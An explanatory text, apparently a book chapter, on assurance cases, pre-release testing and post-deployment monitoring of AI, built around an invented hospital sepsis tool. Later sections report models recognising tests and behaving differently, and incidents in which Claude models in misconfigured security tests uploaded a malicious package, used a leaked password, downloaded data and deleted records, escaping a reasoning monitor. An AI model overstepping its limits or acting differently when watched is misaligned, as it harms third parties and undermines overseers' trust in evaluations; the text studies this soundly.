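The best-known method for machine learning is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published at York as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers carry out set activities, keep the results as evidence and use them to fill in a GSN argument template. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a trial of AMLAS on the pedestrian-detection component of an emergency brake.

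AMLAS helps developers turn a hazard into a requirement that a model can be trained to meet and tested against. In an example from the guidance, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model, this means that no box it draws around a person in the camera image may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

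The method covers only the machine-learning component, and its argument rests on the stated assumption that the requirements from the wider system are correct. If the hospital had given the sepsis tool's developer the wrong timestamp as a system requirement, the developer could have completed all six stages and still produced a useless tool. But the assumption would at least have been in writing, so a doctor could have challenged it.

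Researchers have also applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid, and retrained the model with a penalty for making them. In 984,269 decision points from past intensive-care records, doctors had made hazardous decisions 21,489 times. The original model recommended them 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors.

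Habli and colleagues report a larger effect from a related study of vasopressors. The original model recommended a sudden large change of dose in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for doctors. After the researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised such jumps, the figure fell to 8 per cent.

Both studies show that naming a hazard early gives developers something measurable to train against. They provide much less evidence about patients. Festor and colleagues penalised hazardous decisions during training, then counted those same decisions in the training data. They also note that medicine has no clear threshold for low blood pressure, and that a doctor may have had reasons that the records do not contain.

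AMLAS is about safety, but *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extended assurance cases to ethical goals. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has since developed this approach with York into Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. The institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* explains that teams can use its open-source software to draw a case, comment on individual claims and publish the result.

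*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Its fairness argument starts with the make-up of the design team, before any data is collected, and continues through testing and use. It also covers the risk that doctors may lose skills if they rely on the tool too much. The method can therefore address questions that error rates don't cover, but the evidence for the answers is often weaker. For example, the minutes of a meeting can show that patients' representatives attended, but can hardly show that anyone took their advice. The institute has also tried the method on digital mental health technologies and, with partners such as the British Antarctic Survey, on digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a real object or organ.

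The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues combines these approaches. Its top level is an ethical argument about benefit, harm, autonomy and justice. A safety argument about the whole system supports it, and the level below covers the models inside the system, using AMLAS for single-purpose models and a separate pattern for general-purpose ones. The argument about justice would cover patients over 65, who received most of the false warnings in intensive care, and the hospital would have to show that no group bears the risks without sharing the benefits.

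Habli and colleagues illustrate the parts with different examples, including a robot that helps people dress, a satellite that detects wildfires and a test of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They do not work through all the parts for any single system, and they call for case studies on real AI systems.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for situations where traditional safety cases do not work, including systems without ground truth and models that a supplier may update without notice. It illustrates them with a government tool that evaluates tenders. Where experts disagree on the right answer, a team can argue that the tool is no worse than the process it replaces. This argument is only as good as the old process, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may never have been certified.

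*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels of trustworthiness for robots, from T0, where no evidence supports a claim, to T5, where trustworthiness lasts through controlled changes. A level would apply only to a specified robot, task and setting. The proposal comes from a survey of research and is meant for comparing systems and preparing standards, not for certification.

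Feakins and colleagues criticise developers of advanced language models for making safety cases too late, when they have tested a finished model, found nothing dangerous and want to justify releasing it. Aerospace engineers base their cases on decisions they made throughout the design as well as on successful tests. Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative for two hazards: models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that hide their real aims during training. For the weapons hazard, a developer could change what the model learns in training instead of only checking what it has learned.

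This advice is sound but has limits. Nobody designs a language model's abilities line by line, and Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of them after training. A case that starts early can include choices of data and training method, but its argument from design will be weaker than one for a jet engine. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety may be one of the hardest goals to achieve with such models.

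### Joint confidence in seven subclaims

Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each of the hospital's seven subclaims. This figure is their degree of belief in the whole subclaim, including its assumptions, whereas a 95 per cent confidence interval reflects only sampling error. The top claim requires all seven subclaims to be true.

Imagine 100 equally likely ways the facts could be, with each subclaim false in five of them. The chance that all seven are true depends on how those failures overlap:

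- **No overlap.** At least one subclaim is false in 7 × 5 = 35 of the 100, so the joint confidence is 65 per cent. This is the worst case.
- **Independence.** The joint confidence is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent.
- **Complete overlap.** All seven are false in the same five, so the joint confidence is 95 per cent. It can't be higher, because the top claim can't be more certain than any one of its parts.

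Barrett and colleagues applied the first two calculations to part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. That part also had seven components. To reach 95 per cent overall, each component needs about 99.3 per cent, whether one divides the permitted doubt by seven (1 − 0.05/7) or takes the seventh root of 0.95. With illustrative values between 60 and 90 per cent, the product was below 20 per cent and the worst-case formula gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. The worst-case sum is exact only when no two of the doubts can be true together, not when the doubts are independent, as they state.

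The subclaims about the sepsis tool are probably not independent, because the results on reliability, explanations and fairness all come from the same 500 past cases. If the diagnoses in those records are wrong, all three subclaims may fail at once. If this shared risk accounts for four of the five percentage points of doubt about each of the three, and everything else is independent, the joint confidence rises from 70 to about 76 per cent, because the failures overlap.

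Other subclaims rarely fail together. Adding too little noise in training may make the privacy subclaim fail, while adding too much may make the reliability subclaim fail. Such pairs lower the joint figure towards 65 per cent. Barrett and colleagues mention further links between claims, such as a shared team or budget.

Shared data does more harm when two tests support the same claim. If each test has a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, two independent tests will both miss it 1 per cent of the time. If both use the same records, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent. A second test of the tool's first version, using the same diagnosis times, would have confirmed the mistake. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method that treats subclaims differently according to how independent and diverse they are, though somebody still has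 to judge how much they share.

Adding a valid subclaim also lowers the overall figure. If the subclaims are independent, adding an eighth at 95 per cent reduces the figure from 70 to 66 per cent, so a team can improve its score by leaving out an awkward subject. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand to reward a more thorough argument, which reintroduces personal judgement. They also recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems, and only after reviewers have checked that the argument is sound.

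Practitioners are wary of such numbers too. Diemert and colleagues used their professional contacts to find and interview 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Interviewees most often gained confidence by having colleagues review the case, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. Diemert and colleagues also cite Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who tried to reproduce published examples of confidence calculations and mostly failed or got implausible results. The hospital would do better to use the percentages to find the subclaim that most needs work than to set a pass mark for the total.

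### Bias, paperwork and missing trials

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may collect favourable evidence and stop looking. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review of 2009, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise. A hospital would run the same risk if it waited until the week before launch to have someone write the case, after it had already bought the sepsis tool and trained the nurses.

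Supporters of Assurance 2.0 respond by making the search for defeaters part of building the case. One person might write a counter-case arguing that the tool is unsafe. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) also describes an approach in which the whole argument consists of reasons why the top claim could be false and a refutation of each. As with hazards, nobody can show that the list of reasons is complete. Some researchers express confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found, such as 11 out of 12. But a team that searches less thoroughly may find only five, resolve them all and appear to have done better.

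Checklists can catch some faults in the reasoning itself. Barrett and colleagues compiled a list of such faults, including circular arguments and terms that change meaning. In the hospital's case, "treatment" might mean a doctor's order in one subclaim and the first dose in another, so the two subclaims would not fit together.

The people who write an assurance case may still miss its weak points, so Barrett and colleagues recommend reviewers from outside the organisation. For example, the evaluator METR examined Anthropic's risk report in 2026. The hospital could hire a doctor from elsewhere and pay the same fee whatever the verdict. That doctor needs the raw test results as well as the finished argument, and enough time before launch for an objection to change the decision.

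Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for advanced AI altogether. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks writing them has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers his objection when work on the case starts with the design, but not when someone writes the case after all the decisions have been made.

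The hardest criticism to answer is that little evidence shows assurance cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues accept that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because studies have shown that they work. Such studies are difficult because serious accidents are rare and safety cases often arrive with other reforms after a disaster. If accidents then become less frequent, researchers can't easily tell which change was responsible.

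For AI tools, researchers could run a cheaper experiment by hiding a flaw, such as the wrong timestamp, in the documents for each of 20 products and asking reviewers to find it. Half the reviewers would receive only the documents, and half would also receive an assurance case based on them. If the second group found fewer flaws, perhaps because a fluent argument had reassured them, hospitals should ask their reviewers to study the evidence before reading the case.

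## Why test results may not hold in real use

A well-argued assurance case can still be wrong about how the system will perform on the wards, because nearly all its evidence comes from before release. The hospital had to assume that real use would resemble its tests. That assumption can fail because the patients differ, or because the users or the model behave differently. A test can also affect more of the outside world than the testers intended.

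### Different patients and different records

The best-known case involves a real sepsis tool, the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Like the tool in the example, it calculates a score every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

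The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so there were more than seven false alarms for each correct one. Of the patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

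These results were much worse than the developer's own, but differences between the patients explain only part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. The developer of the invented tool made much the same mistakes in its first version.

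Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital that opens a cancer ward therefore has reason to doubt its old test results.

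Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it prospectively on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

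The new version is clearly better, but its results at one hospital are still a poor guide to how it will perform at another. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. At these settings, Michigan had almost seven false alarms for each correct one, while Oregon Health & Science University had fewer than three. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

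Live data can make warnings look more accurate than they are. A warning may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

### What people do with good advice

Unlike the sepsis tool, which needs only data that the hospital already records, a chatbot depends on what its users choose to type. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed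 the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Participants either received help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
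| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing how to respond, and worse at naming a condition. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users then failed to pick the right condition from the models' suggestions, only a third of which were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

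Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testers, did not predict these failures. Some models scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20 per cent of their users got the matching scenario right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

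The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*, but the answers date from August to October 2024. Today's models are far stronger and may be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages are out of date. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The finding about test methods should hold for longer, because a higher exam score does not show that users give a model the facts it needs. A developer can find that out only by testing with people.

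### Models that recognise tests

Even when testers recruit realistic users, the results can be misleading if the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. By 2025, researchers had found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 37 openly available models. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people.

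Much of this ability consists of spotting exam-like formatting. When the researchers gave test questions and ordinary requests the same range of formats, the best score fell to 0.62. That is encouraging, because evaluators can change the format of their tests. But wording also affected behaviour. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its answer reduced compliance with harmful requests from 18 to 13 per cent on average. Telling it that the situation was real had a similar effect, so models do not simply behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

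*SayDo* (2026) compared episodes of hazardous robot tasks in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test with episodes in which it did not. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it mentioned a possible test and 39 per cent of those where it did not. This does not show that suspecting a test made the model act more safely, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a test where refusal might be the right answer, but carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

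Even a modest ability to recognise tests weakens the statistical evidence they provide. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without an unsafe act, which would normally support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. If it recognised half of them as tests and was more careful as a result, only the other 1,500 are evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 1 in 500. If it recognised all of them, the results give no bound for real use, and another 3,000 tasks of the same kind would not help.

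The evaluator therefore needs to know which tests the model recognised as tests. One check is to compare how often the model mentions being tested during tests and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in both, except in tests where someone tried to talk the model out of its restrictions. But a model's answers often don't show that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of all six models examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of this difference. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the model mistook a test for real use. A high count is more informative. The same paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because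 the model so often mentioned being tested.

Building tests from real use is more promising. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared the results with what happened after release. For kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a standard set of difficult prompts. The new model also mentioned being tested about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real traffic.

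For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of one form of cheating per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors occurred because the test setup did not fully match the live service, for instance in the tools available to the model. Agents that work mainly through tools are therefore harder to test this way than chatbots. The method also depends on access to users' conversations, although forecasts made from public collections of chats were still useful, if weaker.

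### A test connected to the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error in tests built by an outside partner.

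In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model concluded that it was working inside a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it found out otherwise.

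Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and edited the evidence in front of it. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The model was much more likely to judge single outputs from the incident to be real when it saw them without the surrounding context. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose, so the configuration error cannot be the whole explanation.

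Anthropic had found no warning of anything this severe in its audits before release. Its testers had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. When they later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The result therefore can't show what they would do on a real network, and it would be irresponsible to let them attack one to find out.

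Anthropic is assessing its own products, although it has hired the evaluator METR to investigate independently. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and the safeguards switched off for the tests would be active. That is plausible, but according to the analysis, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI case. The model's reasoning that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion.

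An assurance case that claims the test environment is isolated needs evidence for that claim, such as a failed attempt to reach an outside address before testing begins. A hospital could lose that isolation by connecting a test copy of its sepsis tool to the live paging system, and warnings about invented patients would then send nurses to real beds.

### Field tests and staged release

Field testing involves people in the evaluation without exposing the public to the product. NIST tried this in the pilot of its ARIA programme, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications for avoiding television spoilers, planning meals or planning trips. Each application was tested with a fixed set of prompts, with attacks by testers, and with conversations in which people tried to complete an everyday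 task.

NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. One meal planner scored 6.3 on the fixed prompts but 2.8 in the field test, while a television application rose from 2.3 to 4.3. If the scores are sound, using fixed prompts alone would have overstated the meal planner's risk and understated the television application's. NIST is still working on how to express the uncertainty in these scores.

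In the pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 assessments of 508 conversations, but the example scores cover only validity and reliability. The tests used television spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information, and dietary rules as a stand-in for the risks of personalisation, including harmful bias. Nobody has shown that an application that keeps a plot twist secret will also protect a medical record. Participants were also told to imagine a need, and a single session can't reveal habits that form over months.

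With staged release, a developer or deployer starts with a small group of users and widens access only if the results remain good. The hospital could first run the sepsis tool silently, recording scores that nobody sees, then switch on the warnings on two wards, and later on the rest. A silent run tests the model on current patients and the real data feed without letting the warnings influence diagnoses, but it provides no evidence about how nurses respond. Someone must also decide in advance what to do if the hidden score is high for a patient whom staff have overlooked. The four health systems that adopted Epic's second version could not run both versions silently, because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

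The main drawbacks of staging are delay and the work of running two procedures side by side. Small stages also yield little data. If the two wards see 40 sepsis cases in a quarter and the tool catches 34 in time, the rate is 85 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 71 to 93. That is enough data to reveal a broken data feed or a useless alert, but not a modest shortfall. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing among the first 300. Fairness also remains largely unmeasured, because 40 cases include very few patients from any small group. The first wards are often the most willing, so the nurses there may respond better than those who get the tool last.

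### A randomised trial

Neither method shows what would have happened without the system. A randomised trial does, because chance alone decides who gets it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the AI-supported procedure, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them detect cancers, so the trial tested the radiologists and the software together.

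Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after screening missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it was at most 20 per cent worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the 95 per cent interval includes 1. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists.

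This is much stronger evidence than a test on old images, but it required a large, long trial. Interval cancers are so rare that only about 175 occurred among nearly 106,000 women. The first women joined in April 2021 and the main result appeared in January 2026. A language model could easily be replaced before a trial that long finished. The result applies to version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, and someone still has to argue that it carries over to a later version or another country.

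The trial measured reliability and an important part of safety. The gain in detection was also consistent across age groups and breast densities, which addresses a small part of fairness. The reported outcomes did not include whether the software leaks data, resists attack or explains its findings well. Security and privacy are hard to assess with any of these methods, because ordinary patients and nurses do not try to break in, and a leak may leave no trace in a medical outcome. The hospital therefore still needs to hire people to attack the installed system, even if a trial has shown that patients do better with it.

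## Monitoring a system in use

After the last trial or staged release, the hospital uses the sepsis tool every day on patients whom no test included. It needs to know whether the tool still warns of at least 80 in 100 sepsis cases before treatment begins, and to learn of a decline early enough to respond. Rao and colleagues, who sort monitoring into six categories, call this functionality monitoring. It runs as a loop:

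1. The software logs every score with its time, inputs, model version and threshold, and notes whether a nurse received a warning.
2. Staff draw a random sample of patients, including patients without a warning. If they reviewed only the warnings, they could count the false ones but would never find a missed case.
3. Doctors establish the ground truth by reading the sampled records and deciding who had sepsis and when treatment began.
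4. An analyst compares the results with a baseline. The required 80 per cent is one baseline, and the 83.6 per cent from the tests on old records is another. A fall to 81 per cent still meets the requirement but may be the start of a decline.
5. A rule that the hospital fixed in advance determines how large a shortfall raises an alarm, and who receives it.
6. The doctor responsible for the tool looks for the cause. She can have a data feed repaired, change the threshold, ask the developer to retrain the model, or withdraw the tool.

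In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. They found that software now does much of the watching and alerting, while people still configure the monitor, investigate alarms and respond to them. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. A hospital that buys a monitor should therefore test it too. It could replay last year's records with a deliberate fault, such as a changed laboratory unit, and measure how long the alarm takes.

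### Two kinds of drift

Let *X* be a patient's readings and *Y* the correct answer, sepsis or no sepsis. Drift in the inputs is a change in P(*X*), the mix of readings that reach the model. The new cancer ward caused this kind of drift. Drift in the relation between inputs and answers, or concept drift, is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of sepsis given the readings. If a more dangerous strain of bacteria spreads, 200 of every 1,000 patients with a certain fever and pulse might develop sepsis, up from 100.

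If only P(*Y* | *X*) changes, no test on the inputs alone can detect it. How often such a test raises an alarm depends only on P(*X*), which is the same as before, so it raises alarms exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. More data or a better formula would not help. The same is true of tests on a fixed model's scores, warnings or explanations, because the model calculates all of them from the inputs.

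Input tests also flag harmless changes. The hospital has about 400 sepsis cases a quarter, and these make up 2 per cent of its patients, so it treats about 20,000 patients a quarter. With that many patients, a shift in the average white blood cell count of 3 per cent of a standard deviation is three standard errors from zero, which would be highly significant in a conventional test. No doctor would notice the shift, and the tool's performance would hardly change.

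Still, the two kinds of drift often occur together, and input tests are fast. They detect a change in the units of a laboratory measurement within hours, long before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis.

### Detectors with and without ground truth

*Error-rate detectors* track the model's mistakes over time. They measure what the hospital cares about, but they need the correct answers, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out. *Distribution detectors* compare recent inputs with older ones, so they don't need the correct answers. Treating their alarms as signs of worse performance assumes that the changes they find affect the model.

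A third group of methods tries to estimate performance itself without ground truth, which here means confirmed diagnoses. The simplest relies on calibration. If the tool warns about 72 of 1,000 patients and their average predicted risk is 22 per cent, about 16 of them should have sepsis. If the other 928 have an average risk of 0.43 per cent, the tool should have missed about four cases. The tool is therefore estimated to catch 16 of 20 cases, or 80 per cent. The method assumes the predicted risks are still accurate. If the new strain raises the missed cases from four to 16 without changing the predicted risks, the true share falls to 50 per cent but the estimate stays at 80.

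Other methods identify patients on whom equally plausible models disagree. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The developer trains a model whose last layer yields many slightly different versions of its predictions. On familiar data, the developer repeatedly records the largest share of cases on which any one version contradicts the main model. In live use, the monitor computes the same figure for new patients and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the recorded values.

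Monitoring disagreement between versions of a model should not raise an alarm when the data shift towards patients whom all versions handle alike. Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms for harmless shifts in tests that included predicting whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. Their guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the data change and how the correct answers relate to the inputs. If only that relationship, P(*Y* | *X*), changes, the disagreement stays the same.

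*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead tracks how much each input contributes to the model's outputs, so a shift in an input the model barely uses has little effect on the measure. This method also assumes that the relation between readings and sepsis stays stable. A hospital can use any of these methods as an early warning, but none verifies that the model meets the 80 per cent requirement.

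### How many cases it takes

Suppose the share of cases caught, known as sensitivity, falls from 80 to 70 per cent. The hospital wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time and notices a fall of this size with a probability of 80 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cases is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1]² ≈ 109.

If 2 per cent of patients have sepsis, the hospital will see 109 cases among about 5,450 patients, which takes three and a half weeks. If the recorded diagnoses are unreliable and doctors have to read every file, at five minutes each, the check takes about 450 hours. They can save time by reading only a sample of the files, taking a larger share from patients just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

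The hospital needs about 54,500 patients in total, or roughly eight months of admissions, to detect the same decline in a group that makes up a tenth of patients and has the same rate of sepsis. Detecting a smaller decline, from 80 to 75 per cent, takes longer because it requires about 418 cases, nearly four times as many as the larger one. Until then, the overall figure may not show the group's problem, as happened with the cancer ward. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, gives the same warning about any failure confined to a small part of the data.

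### Late and distorted diagnoses

The calculation assumes that the diagnoses are correct and available. In practice, the obvious cases are confirmed first. Of the 31 patients who develop sepsis in a typical week, 20 might have a confirmed diagnosis within days, and the tool may have caught 18 of them, giving a provisional sensitivity of 90 per cent. A month later, doctors confirm the other 11, of whom the tool caught only seven, and the sensitivity falls to 81 per cent. An analyst who compares last week's provisional figure with final figures from the spring will see a false improvement. Comparing all weeks after the same waiting time avoids this mistake, but it means learning about every decline a month late.

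The tool also changes the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. Of 125 patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment, it warns about 100 and misses 25, and it gives 350 false warnings. Nurses respond quickly, and early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 30 of the 100. Those 30 warnings then look false, so the records contain 70 correct warnings, 25 missed cases and 380 apparently false warnings. Measured sensitivity is 74 per cent instead of 80, and there are 5.4 false warnings for each correct one instead of 3.5. The tool appears to break both parts of its reliability requirement because staff responded effectively to its warnings.

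Monitoring only patients who received no early treatment avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but it can bias overall measures such as the error rate. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Doctors mostly treat patients with high scores, so the untreated ones are mostly low-risk. It is safer to track how often untreated patients with the same score fall ill.

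Even that works only if one of two assumptions holds. One is that, among patients with equal scores, doctors' treatment decisions are unrelated to how ill the patients would become without treatment. This is doubtful on a ward, where a doctor may treat one of two patients with equal scores because that patient looks worse. The other is that any bias in those decisions stays constant over time, which fails if doctors start to distrust the tool.

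Doctors' trust in a model can also make its deterioration harder to detect. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and almost nobody below it. When the model deteriorated mainly for the highest-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect the change, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated for comparison. Withholding the tool's advice for a few randomly chosen patients would restore the comparison, but this is hard to defend ethically with sepsis.

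*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes further distortions, including those that arise when staff consult a tool only for difficult patients or use it in settings its developer never recommended.

### Repeated looks and false alarms

A test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm is reasonable if the hospital runs it once. With 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93, even if the tool never gets worse. If staff also test 20 inputs separately every week, they can expect about 52 false alarms a year from those tests alone, and nurses and doctors would soon ignore the alarms.

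The hospital could divide the 5 per cent by 52 and run each weekly test at about 0.1 per cent. That limits false alarms, but a single week's 31 cases would then have less than a one-in-ten chance of revealing a fall to 70 per cent. This approach is weak because each test ignores the evidence from earlier weeks.

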